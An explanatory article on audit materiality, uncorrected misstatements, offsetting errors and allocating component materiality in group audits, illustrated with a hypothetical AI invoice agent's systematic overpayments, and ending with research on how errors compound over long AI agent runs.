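Even a complete count of small errors can fail to show why one of them is important. *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999) addresses this problem for companies that report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. The bulletin gives the views of SEC staff and is not a binding rule. The SEC explained at the time that more companies had been using "immaterial" adjustments to manage their reported earnings.

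The bulletin considers a company whose misstatements together overstate net income by 4%. No single item is wrong by more than 5%, so management and the auditor conclude that the errors are immaterial. The staff reject this reasoning because a percentage can be a first step but cannot replace an examination of the circumstances. A small misstatement may well be material if it turns a loss into a profit, hides a failure to meet analysts' forecasts, keeps the company within the terms of a loan, increases managers' bonuses or conceals an unlawful transaction.

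Suppose a company reports a profit of $1,000 when it lost $500. If its auditor bases materiality on revenue, the $1,500 error could easily fall below the clearly trivial threshold, even though it turns a loss into a profit. The bulletin is about materiality in general, but the FRC applies the same principle to this threshold. A misstatement below the dollar amount still goes on the list if its nature or circumstances make it more than trivial.

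Deliberate misstatements need particular care. The SEC's staff argue that managers who misstate an amount to improve reported earnings presumably believe investors would care about the difference. Their intent does not make the misstatement material, but it can be strong evidence of materiality. US law also requires public companies to keep books that are accurate "in reasonable detail". This test is separate from materiality, so a deliberate misstatement can be illegal even if it is immaterial.

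The cause of an error matters for the invoice agent too. If the agent overpays $100 because it misread a blurred scan, the amount can go into the subtotal. But a supplier who learns that the company ignores discrepancies under $2,500 might add $100 to each monthly bill. The twelve overpayments would total $1,200 a year, still below the threshold. A reviewer who suspects this should list it separately, whatever the amount. To notice such cases, reviewers have to look into why at least some of the small errors occurred.

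The SEC's staff cite a former chairman's view that companies ordinarily should not spend thousands of dollars to save hundreds. They say the bulletin does not always require companies to correct insignificant errors from routine bookkeeping, such as a missed supplier invoice, but the errors must be insignificant both individually and in aggregate. The invoice agent's overpayments are routine bookkeeping errors, but at $60,000 a year they are too large in aggregate to qualify.

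## How auditors record and evaluate uncorrected misstatements

Auditors list every misstatement they find that is not clearly trivial. The entries that management leaves uncorrected form the *schedule of uncorrected misstatements*, which auditors use to decide whether the accounts as a whole are materially wrong. Errors on the list can also give auditors a reason to look for more earlier in the audit.

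### From discovery to conclusion

Suppose the auditor of the company with the invoice agent finds that a bookkeeper recorded a $9,000 repair bill twice. Costs are $9,000 too high, so profit is $9,000 too low. The amount is above the $2,500 clearly trivial threshold, so the auditor adds it to the list.

The FRC suggests dividing the entries into three classes:

- A *factual misstatement* is one about which there is no doubt, such as the repair bill.
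- A *judgmental misstatement* arises when the auditor considers management's judgment unreasonable, for example in an estimate, or its choice of accounting policy inappropriate.
- A *projected misstatement* is one the auditor has estimated from a sample.

Auditors usually quantify a judgmental misstatement by working out a range of reasonable estimates and, as ICAEW explains, measuring from the end closest to the company's figure. If the auditor estimates future warranty repairs at $30,000 to $40,000 and the company has recorded $58,000, the misstatement is $18,000. Measuring from the middle of the range would give $23,000, so using the closest end favors the company.

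The class affects what management can do about an error. Management can correct the repair bill at once, but it may not accept that its warranty estimate is wrong. A projected misstatement is even harder to correct, because nobody knows which of the unexamined documents contain errors. ICAEW notes that managers are reluctant to "correct" their accounts for an estimate. The auditor can test more items or ask management to search the whole population. If management searches and corrects what it finds, the auditor has to check whether any errors remain.

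Partway through the audit, the list might look like this:

| Misstatement (invented entries) | Class | Effect on profit | Management's reason for not correcting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair bill recorded twice | Factual | $9,000 too low | Too small to matter |
| Warranty costs above the auditor's range | Judgmental | $18,000 too low | Stands by its estimate |
| Staff expense claims, estimated from a sample | Projected | $12,000 too low | No specific claims to correct |
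| 20 overpayments by the invoice agent | Factual | $4,000 too low | Not worth pursuing |
| **Total** | | **$43,000 too low** | |

"Too small to matter" is a weak reason for leaving an error uncorrected because, as the FRC notes, small errors can build up and make a later year's accounts materially wrong. If many small errors remain uncorrected, the auditor may report only their number and total to the board, which is how the last entry records the 20 overpayments.

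The auditor also asks management, and where appropriate the board, to state in writing whether they believe the uncorrected misstatements are immaterial, individually and in total. A summary of those misstatements goes with the statement. Managers who disagree that an item is a misstatement can say so in the statement, but the auditor still has to reach an independent conclusion.

Before evaluating the uncorrected misstatements, the auditor checks overall materiality against the company's actual results. The $43,000 total is below the $50,000 limit, but if profit were $700,000, the limit would be $35,000 and the total would exceed it.

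The auditor then judges the entries individually and together, considering their nature and circumstances as well as their size. For example, a small error from a wrong accounting policy may be material because its effect will grow in future years. If a company puts an amount on the wrong line of its balance sheet, the error may be immaterial even if it exceeds overall materiality, provided both lines are much larger than the error and neither profit nor any key ratio changes.

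Finally, the auditor documents every misstatement on the list, whether the company corrected it, and the reasons for the conclusion. Auditors do not have to report corrected errors to the board, but the FRC suggests that hearing about material ones may help a board review the company's controls.

### When errors on the list call for more testing

According to the FRC, auditors have reason to reconsider the audit plan if the total approaches materiality, or if the nature of the errors and the way they arose suggest there may be others that could be material when added to those on the list.

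This second condition has no minimum amount. The invoice agent's 20 overpayments come to only 8% of overall materiality, but the same system made the same kind of error in the same direction each time. The FRC's examples include an unsuitable assumption or valuation method that the company has applied widely, and an agent that regularly misreads bills closely resembles these. The repair bill could be an isolated slip, though the auditor would want to know why the bookkeeping system didn't block a duplicate.

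The standard does not define "approaches", but ICAEW gives an example in which factual and judgmental misstatements total £90,000 against an overall materiality of £100,000. If there is no sign of management bias, the auditor may conclude that the misstatements are not material, but there is little room for any that the tests missed. ICAEW recommends at least making sure that the company corrects the factual misstatements. The auditor can also ask management to find out why the errors occurred, do more testing in the riskier areas, or lower performance materiality if errors are widespread.

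Both conditions apply in the specimen list. The total of $43,000 leaves only $7,000 for undetected errors. Correcting the two factual entries would reduce the total to $30,000 and raise that allowance to $20,000, but the auditor would still have reason to suspect the other invoices.

Suppose the auditor now tests a large sample of those invoices and estimates that $52,000 of overpayments remain in the books, including the $4,000 already listed. Replacing the $4,000 entry with this estimate raises the total from $43,000 to $91,000. An auditor who had compared only the original list with the $50,000 limit would have accepted the accounts.

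### Errors in opposite directions

All four entries in the specimen reduce profit. If the auditor also found $30,000 of next year's sales recorded this year, that error would overstate profit, and offsetting it against the others would cut the total to $13,000.

The FRC allows this kind of offsetting only within limits. An error that is material by itself is unlikely to be cancelled by another. If a company overstates both its revenue and its expenses by a material amount, its profit may be right, but readers are still misled about its sales. Offsetting may be appropriate within one account or class of transactions, once the auditor has considered whether it contains further undetected errors. ICAEW gives the example of one customer balance £4,000 too high and another £1,000 too low. The auditor reports both errors if they are above the clearly trivial threshold, but can judge their effect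 by the net £3,000.

This guidance does not directly settle the case of the early sales, where the errors are in different accounts and none is material alone. In practice, auditors often look at the net effect on profit. ICAEW's specimen schedule has entries of £7,000, £12,000 and £6,000 that net to £1,000 but total £25,000 gross. Anyone who read only the net figure would think the accounts almost free of error. Small errors that cancel are also weak evidence of accurate bookkeeping, since next year's errors may all move profit in the same direction.

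Companies have used offsetting to commit fraud. Messier and Schmidt (2018), in *Offsetting Misstatements*, recount how managers at Waste Management secretly used one-time gains from selling or exchanging assets to offset about $490 million of expenses and earlier misstatements. The SEC sanctioned the company's auditor, Arthur Andersen, for allowing it.

To see how auditors handle offsetting errors, Messier and Schmidt gave 143 experienced German auditors a case about a fictional listed company. The audit team had found two errors in estimated values, one that raised profit and one that lowered it. The errors were in the same account for some participants and in different accounts for others. Some were also told that the client was one of their firm's largest, that its finance chief was pressing them not to make the corrections, and that the corrections would cost its executives their bonuses.

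| Auditors who required full correction of both errors | No client pressure | Client pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in different accounts | 22 of 23 (95.7%) | 17 of 23 (73.9%) |
| Errors in the same account | 17 of 25 (68%) | 17 of 25 (68%) |

Without pressure, auditors were stricter about errors in different accounts, as the standard implies they should be. Pressure removed most of that difference. The drop comes from only five auditors in a group of 23, so its size is uncertain, although the researchers report that a further experiment confirmed the findings. With each additional year of experience, the odds that an auditor would require full correction rose by 18% without pressure but fell by 15% under pressure.

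In another version of the case, where the net error was larger than performance materiality but smaller than overall materiality, about seven in ten auditors required full correction. Practitioners disagreed about such errors. Some told the researchers that the company need not correct the account because the financial statements as a whole are not materially wrong. Others said that a material error in one account makes the statements as a whole materially wrong. Auditing standards do not clearly support either view, so performance materiality is a limit for planning tests, but it is doubtful whether it is also a limit for judging individual errors.

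### Errors carried over from earlier years

A small error repeated every year can add up to a large one on the balance sheet, which records what a company owns and owes at year end. Suppose a company overstates its expenses by $20,000 a year for five years and each year adds the same amount to a liability, an amount it owes. Overall materiality is $50,000 throughout. Auditors can measure the error in two ways. The *rollover* test counts only the error in this year's profit, while the *iron curtain* test counts everything wrong on the balance sheet at year end, whenever it arose.

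| Year | Rollover: error in this year's expense | Iron curtain: error in the liability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| 2 | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| 3 | $20,000 | $60,000 |
| 4 | $20,000 | $80,000 |
| 5 | $20,000 | $100,000 |

The error would pass the rollover test every year indefinitely, but it fails the iron curtain test from the third year. The SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 108* (2006), which uses the same example with smaller amounts, describes companies that relied on the rollover test until removing the accumulated error would have materially distorted the year's profit, and some of them then proposed leaving the error on the balance sheet permanently.

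The iron curtain test, by contrast, can miss an error in the current year's profit. If the company removes the whole $100,000 in year five, the liability is correct and the test shows no error. But only $20,000 of the reduction belongs to year five. The other $80,000 corrects earlier years, so year five's expense is $80,000 too low and its profit $80,000 too high, which the rollover test would show.

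The SEC's staff therefore expect companies to measure an error both ways and to adjust the accounts if either result is material. If correcting the error in the current year would materially distort that year's figures, as it would here, the company should correct the earlier years' figures instead, even though the error was immaterial to each of those years. It can do so the next time it files those figures, without amending its old reports.

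Applying both tests from the start would have made the correction easier. In year three, the company would have removed $60,000, of which $40,000 belonged to earlier years. That would have understated year three's expense by $40,000, which is below the limit.

The rollover test can also give the larger figure. In the bulletin's second example, a company records $110 of this year's revenue in the previous year and $50 of next year's revenue in this year. Year-end receivables are therefore $50 too high, which is the iron curtain figure, and this year's revenue is $60 too low, which is the rollover figure. With a limit of $55, the error would be material only under the rollover test.

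The bulletin gives the views of SEC staff and applies to companies that file accounts with the agency. International standards do not require both tests. The FRC accepts different approaches and notes that using the same one each year provides consistency, but this helps little if the approach is the rollover test. However, auditors must consider how uncorrected errors from earlier years affect the current accounts, and report that effect to the board. An auditor who did this properly would find it hard to ignore a liability wrong by twice overall materiality.

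### How often auditors let errors stand

Researchers say that auditors "waive" a misstatement when they let the company leave it uncorrected. *The Disposition of Audit-Detected Misstatements* (Braun, 2001) reports that a 1997 study by Wright and Wright found that auditors waived about half of material errors. *The Impact of Changes in the Reporting Environment* examined 458 corrections that auditors at one of the four largest firms proposed in 163 audits during 2002, just after a series of US accounting scandals. The auditors waived 24.2% of them, which the researchers considered a dramatic reduction from earlier studies.

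Closer scrutiny after the scandals is a plausible reason for the fall, but the two figures are hard to compare because the first is a share of material errors and the second is a share of all the corrections auditors proposed. The second also comes from a single firm in an unusual year, so neither is a good estimate of what auditors do now.

*Audit Partners' Role in Material Misstatement Resolution* (Maksymov, Peecher and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 462 audit partners, the senior auditors who sign off on audits. According to the survey, partners find material misstatements in about 9% of audits of public companies and 15% of audits of private ones. They also use qualitative factors to waive errors that at first appear material.

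This can be legitimate, for example when an amount is on the wrong line of the balance sheet. But regulators emphasise qualitative factors mainly to stop companies from dismissing small errors that matter. Messier and Schmidt cite research in which auditors were more likely to consider factors that made an error seem less material than factors that made it seem more material. If that is common, considering qualitative factors loosens the limit more often than it tightens it.

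Audit committees, the board committees that supervise financial reporting, also appear to affect whether misstatements are corrected. Keune and Johnstone (2012), in *Materiality Judgments and the Resolution of Detected Misstatements*, found that committees with more financial expertise were less likely to let managers waive material misstatements. Auditors were also less likely to allow it when their fees were higher. The fee result is surprising because an auditor has more to lose by upsetting a client that pays well, but higher fees may simply have gone with more thorough audits.

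The way audit committee members are paid can counteract the benefit of their expertise. A later study, *Audit Committee Incentives and the Resolution of Detected Misstatements* (Keune and Johnstone, 2015), linked committee members' stock options to more lenient decisions when the company was close to analysts' profit forecast. A member whose options gain value when the company meets the forecast has a personal reason to call an error immaterial.

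*The Costs of Waiving Audit Adjustments*, by Choudhary, Merkley and Schipper, is the largest study of what happens after auditors waive a correction. It uses US audits that the PCAOB had inspected. What appears to be an earlier version covered 1,681 audit clients inspected between 2005 and 2014, according to IMA, an association of management accountants. Waived corrections were associated with less reliable accounts, measured by material misstatements, and with incentives to meet earnings targets. In the year after a waiver, auditors worked more, charged more and proposed larger corrections.

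The University of Arizona (2020), where Choudhary works, says the research found that waivers often lead to higher costs and a greater risk of restatement. That wording is stronger than the evidence, because a company with poor bookkeeping would probably refuse more corrections and restate its accounts more often even if the refusals caused no harm. The association is still useful to an auditor, because a client that leaves many errors uncorrected deserves closer attention the next year.

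### What a list of found errors leaves out

The list records errors but not how thoroughly reviewers looked for them. The company's reviewers found 60 of the invoice agent's overpayments and left 20 uncorrected. If they had checked 1,200 of the year's 6,000 invoices, 60 errors would mean an error rate of 5%, with perhaps 240 more errors in the unchecked invoices. If they had carefully checked all 6,000, the rate would be 1% and no errors would remain to be found. In both cases, the list would show 20 overpayments totaling $4,000.

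A projected misstatement partly fills this gap because it adds an estimate for documents nobody examined. The estimate covers only errors the test could detect in populations the auditor sampled.

Biased estimates can also be missing from the schedule of uncorrected misstatements. Suppose management makes four estimates, each inside the auditor's reasonable range but $10,000 from the middle, always in the direction that increases profit. None is a misstatement by the usual measure, so none goes on the schedule, yet profit is $40,000 higher than with neutral estimates. ICAEW advises auditors to consider such estimates together for signs of bias, which means keeping a record of estimates they have already accepted.

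## Dividing one error limit among many components or delegated tasks

Large companies often have many subsidiaries, and separate teams may audit them. Investors see one combined set of accounts with one overall materiality, so the lead auditor has to decide how much error each team can let pass. A company that reviews an AI agent's work by month or by task has to make a similar decision.

### Two bad ways to divide the limit

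A *component* is a part of a company group that auditors test with its own error limit. The AUASB's definition covers business units, functions and business activities as well as separate companies.

Glover, Prawitt, Liljegren and Messier set out the problem in Journal of Accountancy's *Component Materiality for Group Audits* (2008). Their example is a group with five equal components and an overall materiality of $5 million. Suppose each team uses a limit of almost $5 million, and its work leaves a 5% risk that an error of that size remains undetected. If the five risks are independent, the chance that at least one component contains such an error is

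1 − 0.95⁵ = 22.6%,

or about 23%. With twelve components it would be 46%. Each team has done what the group auditor asked, but the combined accounts are far less reliable than any one team's work suggests.

The risks may not be independent. If one faulty system caused all five components to fail together, the chance of any failure would drop towards 5%, but the undetected error would be $25 million instead of $5 million.

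At the other extreme, the group auditor could give each component a fifth of the limit, or $1 million. If each of the five components has less than $1 million of error, the total cannot exceed $5 million, whatever caused the errors. But this requires much more testing. If each component has $100 million of transactions, the sampling formula with a factor of 3.0 gives 60 items per component for a limit of $5 million and 300 for a limit of $1 million. Most of the extra work guards against a year in which all five components are wrong by almost $1 million in the same direction and nobody notices. Glover and colleagues call this over-auditing because it makes the risk for the group far lower than the auditor needs.

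### What the current standard requires

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) requires a limit between these extremes. Under its *ISA 600 (Revised)*, an auditor who tests an item separately in several components must set a *component performance materiality* for each that is lower than the performance materiality for the whole group.

AUASB's *Application and Other Explanatory Material*, which accompanies the Australian version, explains that the component amounts need not be arithmetical shares of the group's figure and may add up to more than it. Auditors would ordinarily set lower amounts when they split the work among more components. They can set an amount closer to the group's figure for a component that makes up most of the group.

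The group auditor also tells each team to report misstatements above a set threshold, whether or not they have been corrected. This threshold cannot exceed the clearly trivial threshold for the whole group, however many components the group has. The partner in charge judges how the uncorrected misstatements affect the group's accounts.

The IAASB gives no formula for the component amounts. According to its *Basis for Conclusions*, some commenters on the draft standard asked for examples, but the board declined to put any in the standard, partly because readers might take an example as approval of one method.

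Firms therefore use several methods. ICAEW's *Planning and Materiality in Group Audits Demystified* (2026), a set of training slides, lists equal division, division in proportion to size, tables or formulas, and judgment based on each component's risks. It rejects equal division as illogical. In one of its case studies, group materiality is £590,000 and group performance materiality is £501,500. Three trading companies each get a limit of £351,050, which is 70% of group performance materiality, and a riskier French research company gets £250,000. The four limits total about £1.3 million, or 2.2 times group materiality.

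That much slack is reasonable only if the four companies are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction in the same year. Auditors do not always consider this. The slides summarize inspection findings by the FRC and three professional bodies over the previous two years, including that some auditors set component limits mechanically and ignored aggregation risk.

### How the binomial model sets a limit

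Glover and colleagues proposed a way to calculate how far the sum of the component limits can exceed group materiality. Their model treats each component as a trial that fails if the component contains an undetected error at least as large as its own limit. The number of failures then follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in repeated tosses of a biased coin.

For five components with a 5% risk each, the probabilities are:

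| Number of failed components | Probability of exactly this number | Probability of more than this number |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.4% | 22.6% |
| 1 | 20.4% | 2.3% |
| 2 | 2.1% | 0.12% |

The group auditor in the example accepts a 2% risk for the group. Under the model, two is the smallest number of component failures that the group will exceed no more than 2% of the time. Dividing five components by two tolerated failures gives a multiple of 2.5. The component limits can therefore add up to 2.5 × $5 million = $12.5 million, or $2.5 million each. Two failed components with errors of $2.5 million each would add up to exactly the $5 million group limit.

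For equal components, the calculation reduces to

component limit = group materiality ÷ tolerated failures.

The auditor uses the $12.5 million to plan the tests. After testing, the auditor adds up the known and projected misstatements from all five components and compares the total with $5 million.

Because the number of tolerated failures must be a whole number, a small change in the accepted risk can cause a large jump in each component's limit. If the auditor accepted a group risk of 2.3% instead of 2%, the model would tolerate only one failure and give each component the full $5 million, the extreme the authors reject because of its 23% risk. The contradiction arises because the model treats a total exactly equal to materiality as acceptable. In practice, two failed components could easily contain a little more than $2.5 million each, which would take the total over $5 million. The 2.3%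 chance of two or more failures is therefore a more realistic estimate of the group's risk than 0.12%.

The published multiples are somewhat more conservative than the raw results and change more smoothly. ICAEW's slides include a table of multiples for the same method, which gives these limits for components of equal size:

| Components | Multiple | Limit for each, as a share of group materiality | Share under equal division |
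|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 75% | 50% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 50% | 20% |
| 12 | 3.5 | 29% | 8.3% |
| 25 | 4.5 | 18% | 4% |
| 50 | 6.0 | 12% | 2% |

An auditor cannot always apply these figures directly under the current standard. If group performance materiality is the customary 75% of group materiality, each of two equal components would get exactly that amount, but the IAASB requires each component's amount to be lower than group performance materiality.

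Components usually differ in size. In another example from Glover and colleagues, group materiality is $1 million, the component limits can total $2.5 million, and five components have revenues from $20 million to $60 million. Dividing the $2.5 million in proportion to revenue gives the smallest component $250,000 and the largest $750,000. By the sampling formula, both would need 240 items, although one is three times the size of the other. Dividing in proportion to the square root of revenue gives them about $360,000 and $623,000. The largest component then gets more testing, with about 289 items compared with about 167 for the smallest.

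The paper adds a safeguard for groups with a few large components and many small ones. If a group has three large components and 35 small ones, its 38 components would justify a high multiple, but the three large ones together should get no more than twice group materiality, the amount for a group of three. Otherwise, adding dozens of tiny subsidiaries would loosen the tests of the most important companies.

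Stewart and Kinney (2013), in *Group Audits, Group-Level Controls, and Component Materiality*, found that the methods then in use varied widely, lacked theoretical support, and could either miss the audit's objective or meet it at excessive cost. They proposed a Bayesian model, which starts with an estimate of how likely errors are and revises it as evidence comes in. The model combines the assurance from all the components and accounts for the group auditor's knowledge of the group's structure and controls, as well as any lower limits that local law imposes. It then searches for the set of component limits that reaches the required assurance most efficiently.

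Their numerical results suggest that efficient group audits depend heavily on group-level controls and on arranging components into subgroups. This usefully corrects the binomial model, which gives the same limits to five companies with separate bookkeepers and five that share one faulty system. But the auditor has to quantify beliefs about the controls, and a company that has just started using an AI agent would have little basis for doing so.

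### The invoice agent's twelve monthly batches

A company could apply the binomial model to the invoice agent by treating each month as a component. Each monthly batch has 500 invoices worth $400,000, including 25 overpayments that total $5,000.

With a 5% risk for each month and a 2% risk for the year, the model allows two failures in twelve. The multiple is 12 ÷ 2 = 6, so the monthly limits can add up to $300,000, or $25,000 each. Even a reviewer who measured each month's $5,000 error perfectly would pass the month, because the error is below $25,000. All twelve months would pass, but the year's overpayments total $60,000, more than the overall materiality of $50,000.

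The two tolerated failures also barely meet the 2% condition, since the chance of more than two is 1.96%. If each month's risk were 5.1% instead of 5%, a difference nobody could measure, the model would have to tolerate three failures, and the monthly limit would drop sharply to $16,667.

The published multiple of 3.5 gives a stricter limit, but it would not help here. The table compares three ways of setting the monthly limit. The sample sizes are again based on a factor of 3.0 and no expected errors.

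| Method | Monthly limit | Items to test in a year | Does a month with $5,000 of error pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binomial model | $25,000 | 576 | Yes |
| Published multiple of 3.5 | $14,583 | 996 | Yes |
| One-twelfth share | $4,167 | 3,456 | No |

Only the one-twelfth share, which auditors consider wasteful, would stop the agent. It would also require sampling more than half of the year's 6,000 invoices.

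Glover and colleagues acknowledge that the model does not explicitly consider systematic misstatements, or errors that are immaterial in each component but material in total. The invoice agent has both problems. They argue that effective controls across the group and communication between audit teams reduce these risks. That is plausible when each subsidiary has its own bookkeepers, who make different kinds of mistakes. It is less reassuring for an agent that handles every month in the same way, especially if whoever reviews June's invoices never looks at March's results.

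Comparing all known and projected misstatements with overall materiality gives better protection. If reviewers added up their monthly estimates, they would see the total reach the limit in October. The error goes undetected only if the company treats each month's pass as final and discards the estimate.

The same problem can arise with small errors if reviewers restart their subtotal each month. The subtotal could stay just below $2,500 every month and leave almost $30,000 unreported over a year, so it should carry over from one month to the next.

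The company could also treat every invoice as a component. An equal share of the $50,000 would be $8.33 per invoice, too small to be useful. The binomial model gives a more sensible limit. If 5% of invoices contain an error, the expected number is 300, and the chance of finding more than about 335 is at most 2%. Dividing $50,000 by 335 gives a limit of about $149 per incorrect invoice. The agent's overpayments average $200, which exceeds that limit.

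The model works better here than for the monthly batches, which all contain some error. Of the invoices, 95% have none, so little can build up below the limit. The $149 is most useful as a rough check on the agent's average error at this error rate. The figure assumes that someone has measured the 5% and that the errors are independent. If the rate temporarily rose to 7%, the agent would make 420 errors, which at $149 each would total more than $62,000.

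### How direction and correlation change the total

The size of a total depends on whether the errors in it tend to point the same way. Suppose the agent still makes 300 errors of $200 each, but every error is equally likely to be an overpayment or an underpayment, regardless of the others. The average total over many years would be zero. Its standard deviation, which measures how far a typical year's total lies from that average, is

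$200 × √300 = $3,464.

In about 95% of years, the overpayments and underpayments would largely offset each other, leaving a net error of at most $7,000, compared with $60,000 if all 300 errors were overpayments.

The square root appears because each new random error is as likely to shrink the total as to enlarge it. When errors are independent, their squares add up, so *n* errors of size *s* have a sum of squares of *ns*² and their total has a standard deviation of *s*√*n*. Errors in the same direction never cancel, so their total is *ns*.

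Most real errors probably fall between these cases. *Correlation* measures how strongly two errors tend to go in the same direction, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they always match. If every pair of errors has a correlation of *ρ*, the standard deviation of the total is

*s* × √(*n* × [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]).

For the agent's 300 errors and a correlation of 0.1, this is $19,256, more than five times the figure for independent errors. Such a small correlation has a large effect because 300 errors form 44,850 pairs, and each pair adds a little to the spread. The correlation would be 0.1, for example, if about 66% of the errors were overpayments in some years and about 66% were underpayments in the others, with both kinds of year equally common. A manager who looked at a handful of errors from one year could easily mistake such a split for chance.

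The differences widen as the agent makes more errors:

| Number of $200 errors | Standard deviation, independent directions | Standard deviation, correlation of 0.1 | Total, all in one direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | $1,732 | $5,020 | $15,000 |
| 300 | $3,464 | $19,256 | $60,000 |
| 1,200 | $6,928 | $76,179 | $240,000 |

When the number of errors quadruples, the standard deviation of their total doubles if their directions are independent, while the total itself quadruples if they all go the same way. In the correlated case, the standard deviation almost quadruples, so even a weak common cause eventually matters more than chance. If every error is a $200 overpayment, 250 of them reach the overall materiality of $50,000. If the directions are independent, the standard deviation reaches $50,000 only after 62,500 errors, which an agent with a 5% error rate would make in processing 1.25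 million invoices.

*Bias* is the average error after overpayments and underpayments have offset each other. For a biased agent, the total is roughly

*n* × bias, give or take a random amount that grows with √*n*.

A company that gives an agent ten times as much work can expect the random part of the error to shrink as a percentage of spending. The biased part stays at the same percentage, so its dollar amount grows tenfold.

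The same arithmetic helps explain the multiples of group materiality that group auditors use. If each of *n* components contained an error of exactly its limit, in a random direction, the standard deviation of the total would be √*n* times the limit. To keep that equal to group materiality, the limits could add up to √*n* times group materiality. For 5, 12 and 50 components, the square roots are 2.2, 3.5 and 7.1. The published multiples are close to these, at 2.5, 3.5 and 6, although Glover and colleagues derived them differently. If every component's error has the same direction, as with an agent that always overpays, the limits can add up to no more than group materiality, a multiple of 1. Dividing group materiality equally among the components is correct in that case, but it makes the limits stricter than necessary when components err independently.

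A company should be slow to assume that its agent's errors are random, even if the agent favors neither direction. Suppliers have a strong reason to complain about underpayments and less reason to mention overpayments. If the agent makes 150 of each and the suppliers get every underpayment corrected, $30,000 of overpayments remain. The remaining errors are biased, although the original ones were random, because the company corrected only those that suppliers reported.

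### Testing the year as one population

Group auditors can sometimes avoid dividing the limit. Journal of Accountancy's *Qualitative considerations for allocating materiality to components in a group audit* (2014) cites US guidance on a parent company and subsidiaries that record customer debts in the same system. Under this guidance, an auditor who tests the combined debts as a single amount does not need to allocate materiality to components. The AUASB notes that auditors who test this way often still use group performance materiality.

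This works only if the transactions form one population. The AUASB's conditions are that the transactions share the same characteristics and risks, and that the controls over them work consistently. In ICAEW's case study, the three trading companies use one central sales system, so the auditors draw a single random sample of orders from all three.

The invoice agent's twelve batches fit this description better than most subsidiaries would, because one agent processes the same kind of document all year. With performance materiality of $37,500, the company needs a sample of 384 invoices for the year, or 32 a month, which is less work than any of the monthly limits would require. A single month's sample is weak evidence, since 32 invoices would contain no errors about 19% of the time, so the company has to combine the results as the year goes on.

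A change to the agent can split the population. If the company replaces the underlying model in July, errors in the second half of the year may differ from those in the first, so it would be safer to test the halves as two components. The published multiple of 1.5 would give each half a limit of $37,500. If the new model overpaid as much as the old one, each half would contain $30,000 of overpayments, and both would pass. Dividing the $37,500 of performance materiality equally would give each half a limit of $18,750, and both would fail. The equal split is the better choice until the company has evidence that the two models err in different directions.

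## How errors spread through a single agent run

The sampling methods above treat each invoice as one result that is either right or wrong by some dollar amount. An agent takes many steps to produce that result, and a mistake in one step can change the next. This affects how often a run fails and how wrong the result is when it does.

### The per-step formula

Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of making a fatal error at every step. It gets through one step 99% of the time and through two steps 0.99 × 0.99, or 98%, of the time. Its chance of getting through 100 steps is

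0.99¹⁰⁰ = 36.6%.

In general, an agent that gets each step right with probability *p* completes *t* steps with probability *p*ᵗ. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange this to find *H*, the longest run that the agent can complete with probability *s*:

*H* = ln(*s*) ÷ ln(*p*).

| Chance of error per step | Steps at a 50% success rate | Steps at a 99% success rate |
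|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 10 |
| 0.01% | 6,931 | 100 |

Each tenfold cut in the error rate allows runs ten times as long. An improvement from 99% to 99.9% accuracy would barely show up in a single-step test, so Sinha and colleagues argue that short tests understate progress. The last column matters more for routine work because few companies would accept an agent that fails half the time.

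Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same idea to time. METR, a research organization, had tested agents on 170 tasks, mostly in software, and estimated how long each would take a person. Ord found that a constant chance of failure per minute of human work fitted the results about as well as METR's own, more complex curve. Each agent then has a half-life, the length of task it completes half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, this was 59 minutes. The formula implies that the model would complete a two-hour task about 25% of the time and reach an 80% success rate only on tasks of up to 19 minutes. METR's estimate for 80% was 15 minutes, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data.

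The formula assumes that the error rate is the same at every step, that an error at one step doesn't make another more likely, and that the agent never repairs a mistake. Ord offered the constant rate as a rough approximation, and Sinha and colleagues used the formula only to build intuition before testing its assumptions. The formula also treats every error as fatal to the run, but the invoice agent can overpay by $200 and still finish normally.

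### Whether the error rate stays constant

Sinha and colleagues tested the first assumption with a task so simple that most models almost never failed its first step. They gave each model a list of words, each paired with a number. At every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added that number to a running total. The model didn't need to plan or use outside knowledge.

The best of the smaller models in this test had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, it would have had an 86% chance. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the run went on, even though the researchers scored each addition separately and did not penalize a model for starting from a wrong total.

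To find out why, they rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Smaller models did worse than at the start even when the record was entirely correct, so length alone caused some of the decline. Very large models had nearly perfect accuracy with a correct record but made more mistakes as the share of wrong answers rose. Each error made the next more likely, so errors were not independent. The researchers suggest that models trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text will continue a record full of errors with more errors.

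"Thinking" models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. The researchers suggest this may be because the models did not refer back to their answers from earlier turns in their reasoning. If so, the finding may not apply to an invoice run, where the agent has to use its earlier results.

The failure rate on real tasks is also not constant, though the evidence conflicts on whether it rises or falls during a task. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord withdrew his earlier hypothesis and concluded that agents become less likely to fail as a task proceeds. He based this on a new analysis that fitted a more flexible curve to METR's results.

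Zhao (2026) argues in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that such curves cannot support that conclusion, because they mix easy and hard tasks. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 0.1% chance of failure per step and the other half 5%. The agent would complete 51% of 50-step tasks and 46% of 100-step tasks. If all tasks were equally hard, doubling the length would square the success rate, reducing it to 26%. The agent seems to become more reliable after step 50 because most of the hard tasks have already failed by then, but its failure rate never changes within any task. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his first paper.

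Zhao avoids this problem by comparing repeated runs of the same task. If the failure rate is constant within each task, completing a 30-minute task twice should be exactly as hard as completing a 60-minute task once, even when some tasks are harder than others. If the rate falls as a task goes on, the single long task should be easier. Zhao applied this test to two sets of METR's data, covering 20 and 32 models, and found no clear evidence of a falling rate for any model. For the five strongest models in the older set, the results suggested a rising rate.

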